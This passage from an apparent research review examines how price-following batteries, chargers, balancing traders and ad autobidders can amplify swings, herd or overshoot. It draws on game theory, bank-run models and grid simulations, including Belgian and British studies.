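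The 5% figure depends on retailers correctly predicting how all the cars will respond, and Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't try. The protection also fails where electric cars are concentrated, because charging on one crowded street hardly affects a national price. It can't help with British cars that charge at midnight either, because their night rate is fixed.

A more sophisticated forecast doesn't help much if it ignores the reaction to prices. Roozbehani and colleagues tested forecasts based on several past periods instead of one. In their simulations, these forecasts could not stabilise a market from every starting point once $\theta^*$ exceeded about 1.05, but they could damp small disturbances until $\theta^*$ reached about 3.

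Forward contracts protect a household's bill but leave the feedback loop as strong as before. Suppose a household has bought 10 kWh in advance at 20 cents per kWh, and the live price jumps to 50 cents. If it uses only 9 kWh, it can sell the last one back for 50 cents, so it has the same reason to cut down as a household with no contract. Tsitsiklis and Xu make this point about markets that settle first a day ahead and then in real time, for consumers too small to move the price. To weaken the loop, a contract has to shield devices from the live price or give retailers useful information about what their customers will do.

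A simpler objection is that consumers hardly react to prices at all. Giberson, in *Worried About Too Much Demand Elasticity in Electric Power Markets*, called the MIT scenario far-fetched for this reason, and expected grid operators to start paying for fast changes in output long before it became a danger. Kudela, Havranek and colleagues (2026), in *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive*, pooled ninety years of estimates and found that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 1.6% in the short run, or 0.9% in the best-designed studies, with no upward trend in responsiveness. But these figures describe total consumption, which doesn't change when a charger moves 10 kWh from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m., so they could miss the behaviour that matters here. They are also weak evidence about grid-scale batteries, whose owners make money by reacting to prices.

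Price signals are therefore least likely to amplify swings in the day-ahead auction, which can account for reactions before delivery, and most likely to do so when the imbalance price is live, because fast batteries can follow it within minutes.

### Two firms and one shortage

Firms that trade on the imbalance price know about overshoot and try to anticipate it. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) examines whether anticipation is enough to prevent overshoot. Smart balancing is another name for implicit balancing. In the paper's game, a power station fails and leaves the grid 200 MW short. Two balance responsible parties each have a 150 MW asset and must decide whether to depart from their schedules. If one responds, the shortage shrinks to 50 MW and that firm gains $g$. If both respond, they create a surplus of 100 MW, the price penalises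 them, and each loses $l$.

| | Firm B keeps to its schedule | Firm B responds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps to its schedule** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: $g$ |
| **Firm A responds** | A: $g$, B: 0 | A: $-l$, B: $-l$ |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. This game has two in which exactly one firm responds, and neither produces an overshoot, but the firms have no way to agree on who gets the money. In a third equilibrium, each firm responds with probability $p$. Responding must then be worth the same as doing nothing, so

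$$(1-p)\,g - p\,l = 0, \qquad p = \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

Both respond, and overshoot, with probability $p^2$.

To find $g$ and $l$, Lips and Lens simulated the German grid's reserves over two quarter-hours. They varied how long after the failure the firms reacted and the ramp rate, which is how fast an asset can change its output. The fast assets reached full power in 15 seconds and the slow ones in five minutes. The table gives the results under the Dutch pricing rule, with gains and losses on a common relative scale.

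| Reaction after | Asset | Gain $g$ | Loss $l$ | Overshoots, third equilibrium | Overshoots after learning (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | fast | 0.30 | 0.55 | 13% | 14% |
| 1 minute | slow | 0.37 | 0.48 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 minutes | fast | 0.45 | 0.44 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 minutes | slow | 0.42 | 0.37 | 28% | 18% |
| 10 minutes | fast | 0.43 | 0.30 | 35% | 19% |
| 10 minutes | slow | 0.45 | 0.19 | 50% | 23% |

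Late reactions make overshoots more likely because the possible loss falls while the possible gain stays high. This is plausibly because the price has already climbed by then, and few minutes remain in the quarter-hour in which an overshoot can cost the firms money. Lips and Lens therefore criticised TenneT for lengthening the delay on its live data from two minutes to five after oscillations in the Dutch reserves. The longer delay could make overshoots more likely if it causes firms to react later in the quarter-hour. Slow assets also make overshoots a little more likely, but the resulting swings are gentler, so a limit on ramp rates may still be worthwhile.

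The last column comes from simulated firms that learn from experience. Each firm keeps one score for responding and another for holding back. It updates the scores using what it earned and, at a lower weight, what the other choice would have earned. It then picks the higher-scoring option more often. In the sample runs, one firm ended up responding almost every time and the other only occasionally. Overshoots continued because neither firm's overall results led it to change its behavior.

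Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in smart balancing, not specific to how one country runs it. Overshoots occur even under favourable conditions, where both firms know the payoffs, the operator's reserves work as designed, and neighbouring grids don't interfere. This is because responding is profitable only if the other firm holds back, and neither firm knows what the other will do. The firms could remove that uncertainty by agreeing to take turns, but not by getting better price data.

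However, the learning results are weaker evidence than they look. Two firms that chose by coin toss would overshoot 25% of the time, so the higher averages may largely reflect the randomness the researchers built into the firms' choices. When the simulated firms always picked the higher-scoring option, the average fell below 1%. Lips and Lens consider some randomness realistic for both people and learning software, which seems fair, but the size of the risk depends heavily on the amount of randomness.

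The risk of overshoot also depends on the number of firms and whether they act independently. If 300 firms with 1 MW each responded independently with a probability of two-thirds, their combined response would be within about 16 MW of the required 200 MW about 95% of the time. If all 300 ran the same program on the same data, they would supply either 300 MW or nothing. Real markets fall between these two cases. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (2026) reports overshoots in a simulated Belgian market whose firms ignored their own effect on the price.

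### Autobidders that never settle

Bidders in advertising auctions also react to prices that they themselves set. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies autobidders with a target return instead of a fixed budget. Each one has to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than that value. (The same rule works for an advertiser who wants €2 of sales per euro spent if all the values are halved first.) The software multiplies every value by a number $m$ and bids the result. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

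Let $U$ be the value an autobidder wins minus what it pays. If $U$ is positive, there is room to bid more, so the software raises $m$. If it is negative, the software lowers $m$. In continuous time, the rule is

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = U.$$

The smallest interesting case has two advertisers and two ad spaces. Anna values the spaces at 2 and 1, and Ben values them at 1 and 2. While both multipliers equal $m$, each advertiser wins their favourite space and pays the other's bid of $m$. Both multipliers rise to 2, where each advertiser pays 2 for a space worth 2. If Anna's multiplier is instead 2.1 while Ben's is 2, Ben pays 2.1 for a space worth 2, so his software bids less. That makes Anna's space cheaper, so her software bids more. The gap widens until Ben's multiplier has dropped to 1 and Anna can afford both spaces. Had Ben started slightly ahead, he would have won both. When one advertiser wins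 both spaces, their total value is 3 instead of 4.

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two bidders' multipliers always settle if the multipliers stay bounded and each auction is a tiny part of the total. A third bidder can prevent this. Suppose Anna's bids set the price of Ben's favourite space, Ben's set the price of Carla's, and Carla's set the price of Anna's. If Anna bids more, Ben has to cut back, which makes Carla's space cheaper. Carla then bids more, Anna has to cut back, and the same changes follow in reverse. In the simulations, this cycle continued indefinitely. Four bidders in a ring could settle into either of two patterns of alternating high and low multipliers. Five kept cycling, because an odd number of bidders can't alternate all the way round.

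Unlike the electricity loop, these cycles can occur without a delay, because the software adjusts continuously to current prices. They depend on the payment rule. If winners pay their own bids, the same software always settles at a multiplier of 1, although multiplying every value by the same number may be a poor way to bid under that rule.

Real software adjusts in steps, and large steps cause further trouble. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, gave Anna and Ben equal starting multipliers and updated them by

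$$m_{t+1} = m_t\, e^{\eta(2-m_t)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Near the resting point of 2, each round multiplies a small deviation by $1-2\eta$, so the feedback gain passes 1 when $\eta$ passes 1. At $\eta = \ln 3$, or about 1.10, a multiplier of 1 becomes 3, then 1 again, and so on forever. From about 1.61 upwards, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the system is chaotic. Its multipliers can follow paths that never repeat, and a tiny difference at the start can grow until prediction becomes useless.

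The chaos in this example disappears, leaving a two-step cycle, if the software never lets the multiplier fall below 1. That limit is sensible because lower bids only give up worthwhile purchases. Average revenue and total value were the same in the chaotic case as in the calm one. In a different example, with a single autobidder and minimum prices, both averages fell well below their calm levels. The researchers also built a market that closely imitates Chua's circuit, a chaotic electronic circuit, and found strong numerical evidence of chaos there without large steps. But they chose its bidders, values and minimum prices to imitate the circuit, and an ordinary ad market is unlikely to have the same arrangement.

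In both papers, the autobidders know their values perfectly and the same auctions repeat every round. Live platforms have noisier data and a changing mix of advertisers, which could break up a cycle or push a market from one stable state into another. Such a switch could be as sudden as a flash crash, but the bidding rule would not reverse it.

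## Theory: when hoarding and rule-breaking spread

In the feedback loops described so far, participants respond to a price that has already moved. They can also act on what they expect others to do, and sometimes that expectation alone causes a shortage. Economists' standard model of this is the bank run.

### Why calm and panic can both last

A bank lets depositors withdraw their money at any time but ties most of it up in long-term loans. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that this gives even a healthy bank two possible equilibria, one in which depositors stay calm and one in which they run on the bank.

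Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example in which 100 people deposit $1 each in a bank. The bank's investments return $1 per dollar if it cashes them in after one period and $2 after two. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Twenty-five people turn out to need their money early. Paying them uses up $32 of investments, and the other $68 grows to $136, which gives the remaining 75 people their $1.81 each.

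Those 75 depositors have no reason to withdraw early as long as they expect the others to wait. But if 57 people withdraw, each person who waits gets only $1.26, less than the $1.28 they could have withdrawn. If 79 try to withdraw, the money runs out before the last of them is paid. A depositor who expects more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw does better by joining the run, so if everyone expects a run, they all withdraw and cause one.

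Moving people from one equilibrium to the other takes something nearly all of them see. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is in trouble. Even readers who know the story is false may withdraw their money, because other readers might believe it.

### Ten batteries

The same logic can apply to stored electricity. Suppose ten cold stores on a small island grid each have a battery holding 1 MWh. Supply will be tight for the next hour, and the grid operator needs the energy from at least six of them to avoid a power cut. It pays a fixed €300 per MWh to every owner who sells. An owner who holds back and doesn't need the energy can sell it later for €100. In a power cut, a store with a full battery keeps its freezers running, while a store that has sold its energy loses €1,000 of food.

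| | Power stays on | Power is cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner sells now** | €300 | −€700 |
| **Owner holds** | €100 | €0 |

If at most four of the other nine owners hold, an owner does best to sell, because at least six batteries will then be available. If five or more hold, the power cut will happen anyway, so the owner does best to hold too. Without randomised choices, the game therefore has two stable outcomes. In one, all ten owners sell and earn €300 each. In the other, all ten hold and the island loses power even though its batteries store 10 MWh, 4 MWh more than it needed.

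Holding can be an owner's better choice even if it isn't convinced that a cut is coming. If it thinks each of the others will hold with the same probability, independently of the rest, holding becomes better once that probability passes about 39%. A public warning of scarcity is meant to bring more batteries to market, but it could raise every owner's estimate above that level at the same time.

A guarantee can remove the bad outcome. If the operator credibly promised to pay for any spoiled food, selling would be the best choice whatever the others did. All ten would sell, and the operator would never have to pay. Government deposit insurance protects a bank in the same way in Diamond and Dybvig's model. A price that rose above €1,000 as soon as a cut looked likely would also work, because selling would then be better than holding even in a blackout.

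### Saving for a worse hour

Most holding back, unlike this, limits itself, because each owner who waits makes waiting less profitable for the others. Suppose the same ten batteries are on a grid with no danger of a cut, and prices move freely. If all ten owners sell at 18:00, the price is €100 then and €200 at 19:00. Each owner who waits raises the first price by €10 and lowers the second by €10. Five owners will wait, and both prices will be €150. A sixth who waited would earn €140 instead of €150.

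Here each owner who holds energy makes holding less attractive to the others, so the reaction corrects itself. The batteries also help by moving energy to the hour when it is scarcer. Holding spreads only if it makes others want to hold too, which can happen when owners keep energy for their own protection, as the cold stores did, or when the current price can't rise enough to make selling worthwhile.

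In *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding*, Hansman, Hong and colleagues (2023) used supermarket scanner data to study how fixed prices affect hoarding. When prices are slow to rise, shoppers can stock up before the increase. This speculation explained a meaningful part of recent hoarding episodes, but precaution explained more. Battery owners on fixed tariffs could have both motives.

Battery owners could also hold back power deliberately to raise the price, much as ride-hailing drivers have logged off together to raise fares. Unlike a run, this requires either an agreement or one owner with enough batteries.

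### How far the run model carries

The bank-run model shows that a run is possible, but not how often one will happen. According to a Cato Institute critique, the theory fits the history of US banking poorly. There is even less evidence for batteries. The example above depends on three conditions that would rarely hold together on a large grid: a fixed price, very little spare supply and owners who badly need backup power.

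More information about what others are doing isn't always safer. In *Observing Actions in Global Games*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021) studied players who each get a private, imperfect signal of the others' actions. The game had only one equilibrium when the signals were poor, but when they were precise the players could coordinate on several, including a run. A live feed showing how many neighbouring batteries had stopped selling might therefore make panic easier, although the model is too abstract to show how detailed the feed would have to be.

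Hoarding can also spread without a second equilibrium. In *Supply Chain Networks* (2026), buyers who expect suppliers to ration them order more than they need, which spreads the shortage to suppliers that weren't short. Because the model has a single equilibrium, only a real shortage can start the hoarding; fear alone can't. Rented computing seems closer to this case. A customer who needs 100 processors and expects to get half of what it requests will ask for 200, and if the first provider can't supply them, the customer will try the next.

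### Defection and the internet's back-off rule

In a run, people would cooperate if they trusted the others to do so. Defection is harder to stop in a commons problem, such as overfishing, because people gain by breaking the rule even if everyone else keeps it. The person who takes more gets all of the benefit and bears only a little of the damage.

The internet has had such a problem since the 1980s. Computers send data in small packets, and when a link is full, some packets are delayed or lost. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers treated late packets as lost and sent them again, so the links filled up with copies. Nobody was cheating, and each reaction made sense on its own, but together they caused a flash crash in available supply.

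The computer scientist Van Jacobson and colleagues ended these collapses by changing the sending software. In the version that became standard, a sender slowly increases the amount of data in transit, by about one packet per round trip, until a packet is lost, then halves it. When a link fills up, all the senders slow down and the queue clears.

A sender gains a lot by slowing down less than others after losing packets. Suppose two senders share a link and lose packets at the same moments. One follows the rule and halves its rate after each loss, while the other cuts its rate by only an eighth. The second sender's average rate will be five times the first's. If both cut by an eighth, they return to equal shares but lose packets more often.

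*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) analysed what happens if every sender picks the settings best for itself. With older software, the result was reasonably efficient, because aggressive senders spent a lot of time recovering from their own packet losses. Newer software recovered faster, so aggressive senders were held back much less, and selfish senders then used the network very inefficiently. A simple change in how routers drop packets could restore most of the efficiency.

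Cheating has not caused the feared collapse. One likely reason is that the back-off rule is part of the operating system, and few users would know how to change it. A small number of software companies choose the rule, and they don't always choose the gentlest one. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) reported that a single connection using Google's BBR method could take 40% of a link while sharing it with as many as 16 conventional ones. Similarly, owners of car chargers are unlikely to rewrite the software to skip a randomised delay, but a manufacturer could do it for all of its customers in one update.

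### When missing a schedule is cheaper

Power traders face a similar temptation. Suppose a retailer is 10 MWh short for the next quarter-hour. Buying the power on the intraday market would cost €300 per MWh. If it does nothing, it will pay the imbalance price, which it estimates has a 70% chance of being €100 per MWh and a 30% chance of being €500. The expected price is therefore €220, so the retailer saves €800 on average by missing its schedule.

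Ten megawatt-hours in a quarter-hour is 40 MW, which the grid operator's reserves can easily cover. If 50 retailers make the same calculation, the grid is 2,000 MW short. The imbalance price will then probably be €500 or more, and most of them will wish they had bought cover. A trader who foresaw this would buy, so the temptation limits itself if the imbalance price rises far enough in a shortage. If the pricing formula keeps it below the cost of cover, every retailer gains by staying short, while the risk of a blackout falls on everybody. (Incentives of this kind played a part in the large German imbalances of June 2019.)

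### Gaming the quarter-hour

A battery owner can also profit by making an imbalance worse for a minute or two. Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, traced this to a mismatch in timing. The grid operator activates reserves continuously, and the bids it accepts from minute to minute determine the imbalance price. But it bills each firm for its total imbalance over 15 minutes. A firm can therefore worsen the imbalance in the minute that most affects the price and make up for it in the other 14.

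The researchers modelled a 10 MW, 20 MWh battery using 2023 data from Belgium and the Netherlands. In each case they fixed the battery's total energy for the quarter-hour and compared a steady output with the most profitable minute-by-minute pattern.

In one Belgian example, from the evening of 25 March 2023, the grid had a small surplus and the imbalance price was negative, so the battery earned money by charging. Charging steadily at 2.6 MW gave a price of −€84.75 per MWh. In the more profitable pattern, the battery discharged at full power in the seventh minute, when the surplus was already greatest. The operator had to accept more extreme bids, and the price dropped to −€351.26, which the battery collected on all its charging. The paper reports an extra profit of €692.90, but 2.6 MW for a quarter of an hour is 0.65 MWh, so the gain is about €173. The paper's other Belgian profit figures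 do account for the quarter-hour duration.

In a second Belgian case, the battery would have turned a surplus into a shortage and lost €304.60 if it had charged steadily at 8.9 MW. Instead, it discharged in the first minute, which triggered a slower reserve that stayed on for the rest of the quarter-hour. The battery could then charge just as much without reversing the imbalance, and it made €195.30.

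Extreme bids move the price more in the Netherlands, where a single bid can set it, than in Belgium, which uses an average. In one Dutch example, a battery worsened the imbalance for most of the period and was still paid.

These results show that the rules contain a loophole, but not that anyone has used it. The modelled owner knows in advance what the grid will do each minute, whereas a real trader would sometimes pick the wrong minute and lose money. The model also assumes that no other battery reacts. The researchers picked the quarter-hours to illustrate the strategies, so the results don't show how often the opportunity arises.

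The danger is that many batteries would exploit the loophole in the same minute. One battery can exploit it alone, so the loophole isn't a flash crash in itself. In the March example, the battery swings by about 13.5 MW between charging and discharging, so ten of them would swing by 135 MW. Continental reserves could handle that, but the swing would come when the grid was already under the most strain. Karimi Madahi and colleagues suggest billing in five-minute periods, which would leave batteries less time to make up for the harmful minute.

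### Brandt's argument

Tobias Brandt and Dirk Neumann argue in *When Common Knowledge Becomes Common Doubt* (2014) and *Chasing Lemmings* (2015) that traders who each reason correctly can also cause a flash crash, if they are mistaken about what game they are playing. Most other explanations blame a bad rule or a panic. Both papers use hypergame theory, which allows each player to have a different picture of the game. Brandt and Neumann argue that fast information technology makes traders unsure of the situation they are in. A crash can then be an equilibrium, and prices recover once the confusion clears. Brandt later extended the argument to the automated management of energy demand.

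The earlier game with two firms and one shortage, in which a firm profits from responding only if the other holds back, suggests how this could work. Suppose each firm believes that its software is faster and that the other will see its response and hold back. Given that belief, each firm is right to respond, so both do, and they overshoot every time. When both see what has happened, they withdraw and the price returns to where it was.

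The weakest premise is that such mistakes last. Two firms that meet in the same market every quarter-hour would soon find out that they are equally fast. Firms have less chance to learn when events are rare, and a software update could make what they learned useless. The crash of May 2010 offers little support for the premise, because the fast traders apparently behaved as usual and the large sale followed a fixed rule. The trading records also can't show what anyone believed about the game.

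A crash can also happen without mistaken beliefs. *Contagious adverse selection* (Morris and Shin, 2012) describes ordinary traders who worry about dealing with better-informed experts. If other ordinary traders are leaving, the next person to accept an offer is more likely to be an expert, so it makes sense to leave too, and the market can empty.

Brandt and Neumann also conclude that flash crashes, combined with herding, may be an unavoidable problem of modern financial markets. That seems too strong. If the trouble is that traders can't tell who moves first, an exchange could collect orders for a short time and execute them together, so that no trader goes first.

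For household devices, a simpler mistake is more plausible. The designer of a charger that waits for the cheapest hour may have assumed that the charger can't affect the price, without considering rivals' speed at all. This assumption is nearly true for one charger but badly wrong when a million run the same software.

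## Simulations of many price-following devices

Many simulations share the charger designer's mistake. They use a price series written in advance, which the simulated devices react to but don't change. These models can produce herding but not the feedback loop of a flash crash. Other models let demand move the price, which made the swings worse in some cases and nearly removed them in others.

### Waiting for a low price

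Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated a million consumers who could each choose when to run an appliance, such as a washing machine. Each consumer has a highest acceptable price and runs the machine when the market price is at or below it. The acceptable price then drops to a random lower value, because the need has been met. While the consumer waits, the acceptable price has a 1-in-1,000 chance in each time step of jumping to a random higher value, because the laundry is piling up.

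The market price fluctuated around an average of 1. Over ten million steps, an average of 979 machines ran at a time, but at the peaks more than 100 times as many did, or about a tenth of all machines. Prices fell below half the average in only 0.14% of the steps, yet 16% of all consumption took place in those steps. The strategy worked well for individual consumers, who paid an average price of 0.65.

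The peaks come from accumulated demand. Consumers who will pay at most about 0.6 can't buy while the price stays near 1, so more and more of them are waiting, and they all buy in the step when the price reaches 0.6. If the price was equally low shortly before, few are left to buy. Demand at the same price could therefore differ more than tenfold.

If a step is an hour, a machine that runs once in 1,000 steps runs about once every six weeks, which is unrealistic for a washing machine. But with machines that ran about once in 100 steps, the highest peaks were still almost 100 times the average, so most of the machines must have been running together. More importantly, the model leaves out any effect of demand on the price, as well as lights, ovens and everything else that people use at fixed times. Krause and colleagues call it a toy model. They also question whether an equilibrium price could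 form in such a market, but that is hard to judge from a model where 100,000 machines can start without raising the price.

In *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) replaced the washing machines with home batteries. Each household uses 0.5 kW on average, and random prices imitate the fluctuations of the German intraday market. Every hour, the battery's software compares the current price with a maximum price for charging, which falls as the battery fills. In one example, an empty battery charges at any price below 40 cents per kWh, but a nearly full one charges only below about 20 cents. When the price is too high, the household runs on its battery.

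With these settings, a 10 kWh battery lasts 20 hours, so if the price stays above 40 cents for a whole day, every battery is empty by the end. When the price then falls to 39 cents, they all start charging at 2 kW, raising each household's draw from 0.5 kW to 2.5 kW. The average price in the simulation was also about 39 cents, so this surge can come when power isn't especially plentiful. Han and colleagues warn that the batteries would then add a demand peak while supply is limited.

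Without batteries, random variations in the households' demand cancelled out, and total demand never reached twice its average. With batteries, extreme demand was far more common than a bell curve would predict, a pattern called a heavy tail. The grid load was often near zero or near its maximum and seldom in between. Once batteries were large enough to cause extreme peaks, increasing their size further made the peaks rarer but higher. Slower price changes made extreme peaks less likely, because high prices lasted longer than the batteries' charge and households had to buy anyway.

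Every battery in this model has the same size and settings, and none of them forecasts. If the price limits for empty batteries ranged from 30 to 50 cents, they would start buying at different times over several hours as the price gradually fell, although a sudden drop could still trigger most of them at once.

The price is again independent of demand, an assumption that British records suggest is no longer realistic for batteries. *Decarbonising price formation* (2026) examines the market in which Britain's grid operator buys balancing power. In 2025, batteries as a group routinely set the price in this market, though no single unit had much control. The five most influential of the 137 units accounted for only 13.8% of the occasions when a battery set the price.

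### Reactions that spoil the forecast

Devices can also follow a physical signal. Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?*, simulated fridges on a simple electrical circuit that postpone cooling when the voltage drops below 98% of normal. After a disturbance, all the fridges held back at once and the voltage shot up. They then switched on together, and it fell further than it had at first. The swings continued even after the original disturbance had ended. When the fridges reacted at random moments instead, the voltage stayed stable, provided the researchers had tuned the settings properly. (Britain requires a random delay in car chargers for a similar reason.)

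In a second experiment on the same circuit, washing machines waited for low prices, much as in the model by Krause and colleagues, and caused deep voltage drops when they started. The drops were much smaller if each machine checked the voltage before switching on. The circuit has a single power source and no reserves, so the size of its swings can't be used to predict the size of swings on a national grid.

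*Implementing Flexible Demand* (Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) simulates price-following customers in the day-ahead and balancing markets. The model resembles Finland's power system, with about 300 producers and a peak demand of 12.6 gigawatts. Retailers predict demand from past days, giving more weight to recent ones, and buy that amount in the day-ahead auction. Flexible customers then see the prices and shift their daily pattern of use to the cheapest time.

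Suppose a retailer expects a peak at 18:00. Its purchase pushes up the 18:00 price, so flexible customers move their consumption to 14:00. The retailer now has too much power at 18:00 and too little at 14:00, and the grid operator has to correct both errors. After a few such days, the retailer expects the peak at 14:00, which makes 14:00 expensive, and the customers shift again. Kühnlenz and colleagues call this a "never-fulfilling prophecy".

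A small share of flexible customers lowered total costs in the model, but above a certain share, the cost of balancing rose steeply and outweighed the savings. Flexible customers still paid less than the others at every share, because all of a retailer's customers split the balancing cost equally. They therefore had no reason to stop being flexible, which makes this a commons problem, as with the internet's back-off rule. In a separate run, 250,000 appliances of 3 kW, each running for about an hour a day, kept shifting their use between midday hours and also raised costs, though by less.

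The model has no intraday market, where retailers could correct some of their errors more cheaply. It also can't produce a blackout, because it includes an expensive emergency plant that always covers any remaining shortage. The simulated harm is therefore higher costs, and how steeply they rise depends partly on the plant's assumed price of €3,000 per MWh.

### Batteries on the Belgian grid

Belgium's grid operator, Elia, publishes a provisional imbalance price every minute and encourages firms to respond to it. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues simulated what would have happened in 2023 if more batteries had responded to that price.

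For each minute, the simulator adds the batteries' output or consumption to the recorded imbalance of the Belgian grid. It then activates the reserves that firms actually offered at the time, cheapest first, until they cover the imbalance. The reserves used since the start of the quarter-hour determine the provisional price, which reaches the batteries two minutes later, as in reality.

The batteries discharge at full power when the price is above an upper threshold, charge at full power when it is below a lower one, and otherwise do nothing. A full battery can discharge for two hours, and the number of cycles is limited. The researchers tuned the thresholds on 2022 prices for three attitudes to risk. A fifth of the capacity used thresholds tuned for the highest average profit, another fifth used thresholds tuned mainly to avoid the worst losses, and the rest used a compromise between the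 two. None of the batteries forecasts the price or allows for its own effect on it.

The operator's balancing costs were lowest with 200 MW of these batteries, about 12.5% less than with none, and imbalances above 150 MW became rarer. Costs rose as more batteries joined, and from about 450 MW they exceeded what they were with no batteries. The added cost came entirely from overshoots, which the operator had to correct with its own reserves.

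A made-up example shows how the delay contributes. Suppose the grid is 150 MW short at the start of a quarter-hour, and 450 MW of batteries receive the high price two minutes later. They all discharge, creating a 300 MW surplus. After one minute, this surplus has cancelled out the earlier shortage in the quarter-hour's average, so the price soon falls. But the batteries keep discharging for another two minutes, until the new price reaches them. If it is low enough to make them charge, the grid is suddenly 600 MW short. In the terms used earlier, the feedback gain is above 1.

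### Why the quarter-hour looked calm

As the simulated fleet grew, the minute-by-minute imbalances changed markedly, but the 15-minute averages hardly moved because swings between shortage and surplus largely cancelled out. For example, if the grid is 200 MW short for seven minutes, balanced for one and 200 MW in surplus for the other seven, the average imbalance is zero, even though the operator has to find 200 MW of extra power and then get rid of 200 MW.

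The same averaging helps to explain why the batteries still made money. A 10 MW battery that discharges for eight minutes and charges for seven has a net output of only 0.17 MWh. Its owner receives or pays the imbalance price on that amount and owes nothing for the swings in between. The operator pays for reserves in both directions and doesn't recover all of the cost from the firms. The batteries here benefit by accident from the same mismatch in timing that Karimi Madahi and colleagues found a single battery could exploit on purpose.

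Profit per megawatt fell steeply until the fleet reached about 200 MW and more slowly after that, but was still positive beyond 450 MW. These are gross profits before grid fees, so they don't show whether a new battery would pay for itself. Once the fleet reached 100 MW, the most cautious batteries earned more than the middle group. The researchers suggest this is because the cautious batteries respond only to more extreme prices, when an overshoot is less likely. Owners would thus have some incentive for restraint, but falling profits would not push them out of the market before the operator's costs had risen above their starting level.

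### Three ways to calculate the price

The researchers ran the simulation with Belgium's current price formula and two candidates from the discussions around Elia's *Public consultation on the “Real-time price” design note II* (2025). All three formulas combine the prices of automatic and manual reserves.

| Formula | Imbalance under 25 MW | Larger shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Current | A neutral price, midway between the cheapest bids to raise and to lower output | The higher of the average automatic-reserve price and the most expensive manual bid used |
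| Smoothed | Mostly the neutral price, which fades out gradually | Practically the same as the current formula |
| Weighted average | The automatic and manual prices, weighted by the volumes used | The same weighted average |

In a surplus, the current formula takes the lower price instead of the higher one. It has an abrupt edge, because the price can jump when the imbalance goes from 24 to 26 MW. The smoothed formula removes the jump by giving the neutral price a weight of

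$$w = e^{-(I/25)^4},$$

where $I$ is the imbalance in megawatts. The weight is 94% at 12.5 MW, 37% at 25 MW and below 1% at 37.5 MW.

The current and smoothed formulas gave lower costs when the fleet was small, but the weighted average gave the lowest costs from 300 MW upwards. This is probably because a single expensive manual bid can set the price under the current and smoothed formulas, even if the operator uses very little of it. Extreme prices cross more batteries' thresholds, so more batteries respond. This helps when the grid needs more support, but is harmful when the response is already too large. The weighted average also produced fewer provisional prices that were far from the final price, although it was slightly less accurate in a typical quarter-hour.

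Costs followed much the same curve under all three formulas. The researchers concluded that reducing the oscillations within the quarter-hour matters more than picking the best formula, which fits their results.

The recorded imbalances of 2023 already include the reactions of real firms to real prices, and the simulation adds its batteries on top of these, so the 450 MW figure isn't a limit for Belgium's total battery capacity. The simulation also leaves out reserves shared with neighbouring countries, which Belgium began to use after 2023. The thresholds come from 2022, when the energy crisis made prices unusually high, so they may have suited 2023 badly. Because the simulated reserves cover every imbalance within the same minute, the model can show higher costs and faster swings but not a blackout.

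### Cars on a night tariff

The British charging study by Samende and colleagues, at the University of Strathclyde and its partners, included no market price that responded to demand. The households had tariffs with a cheap period that typically ran from 23:30 to 05:30. An aggregator, a company that controls many customers' devices together, scheduled the charging. When 10–20% of homes owned an electric car, charging spread over the whole night. As that share rose, charging bunched around 01:00, the cheapest time in the aggregator's price schedule.

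The researchers tested each of their two simulated networks with a larger and a smaller transformer. The night peak overtook the evening one at the same 30% share in all four cases. The peak ratio reached 2.4 in the smaller network with the smaller transformer and 4 in the other three cases. The voltage also dipped in the early morning, and the imbalance between the three phases of the supply grew.

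The 30% threshold is probably more reliable than the fourfold peak. At the highest share tested, 80%, the 205-home network needed 164 cars, but the trial had only 96 households. The simulation presumably reused some households' records for several homes, which would make charging look more synchronised than it would really be. It also gave every home without a car the same standard demand.

Measured data are consistent with the simulations. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) cites a randomised field trial by Lopez Garcia and colleagues with 708 solar and battery installations in low-income British homes. The households' tariff was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m., and their average demand from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than their evening peak had been before the installation.

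Both peaks were avoidable, because a car that needs two hours of charging can get them at any point in a six-hour window at the same low tariff. The aggregator already controlled when the cars charged, but it aimed to cut each owner's bill, and nobody paid it to spread the charging out.

### When the price can respond

Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, explains why a wholesale price that responds to demand leads to less herding than a night tariff. Charging raises the price in the cheapest hour until it matches the price in the next-cheapest hour, so the charging spreads out.

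Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with an 8 kWh battery that can charge at 4 kW. When prices did not respond to the batteries' behavior, the batteries raised the local peak by 83%, and for 169 hours a year they all charged or all discharged at full power. When prices did respond, the batteries lowered the peak by 6% and moved together in this way for only 7 hours a year. None of the 18 earlier simulations of home batteries that Hirth reviewed had included a wholesale price that responds.

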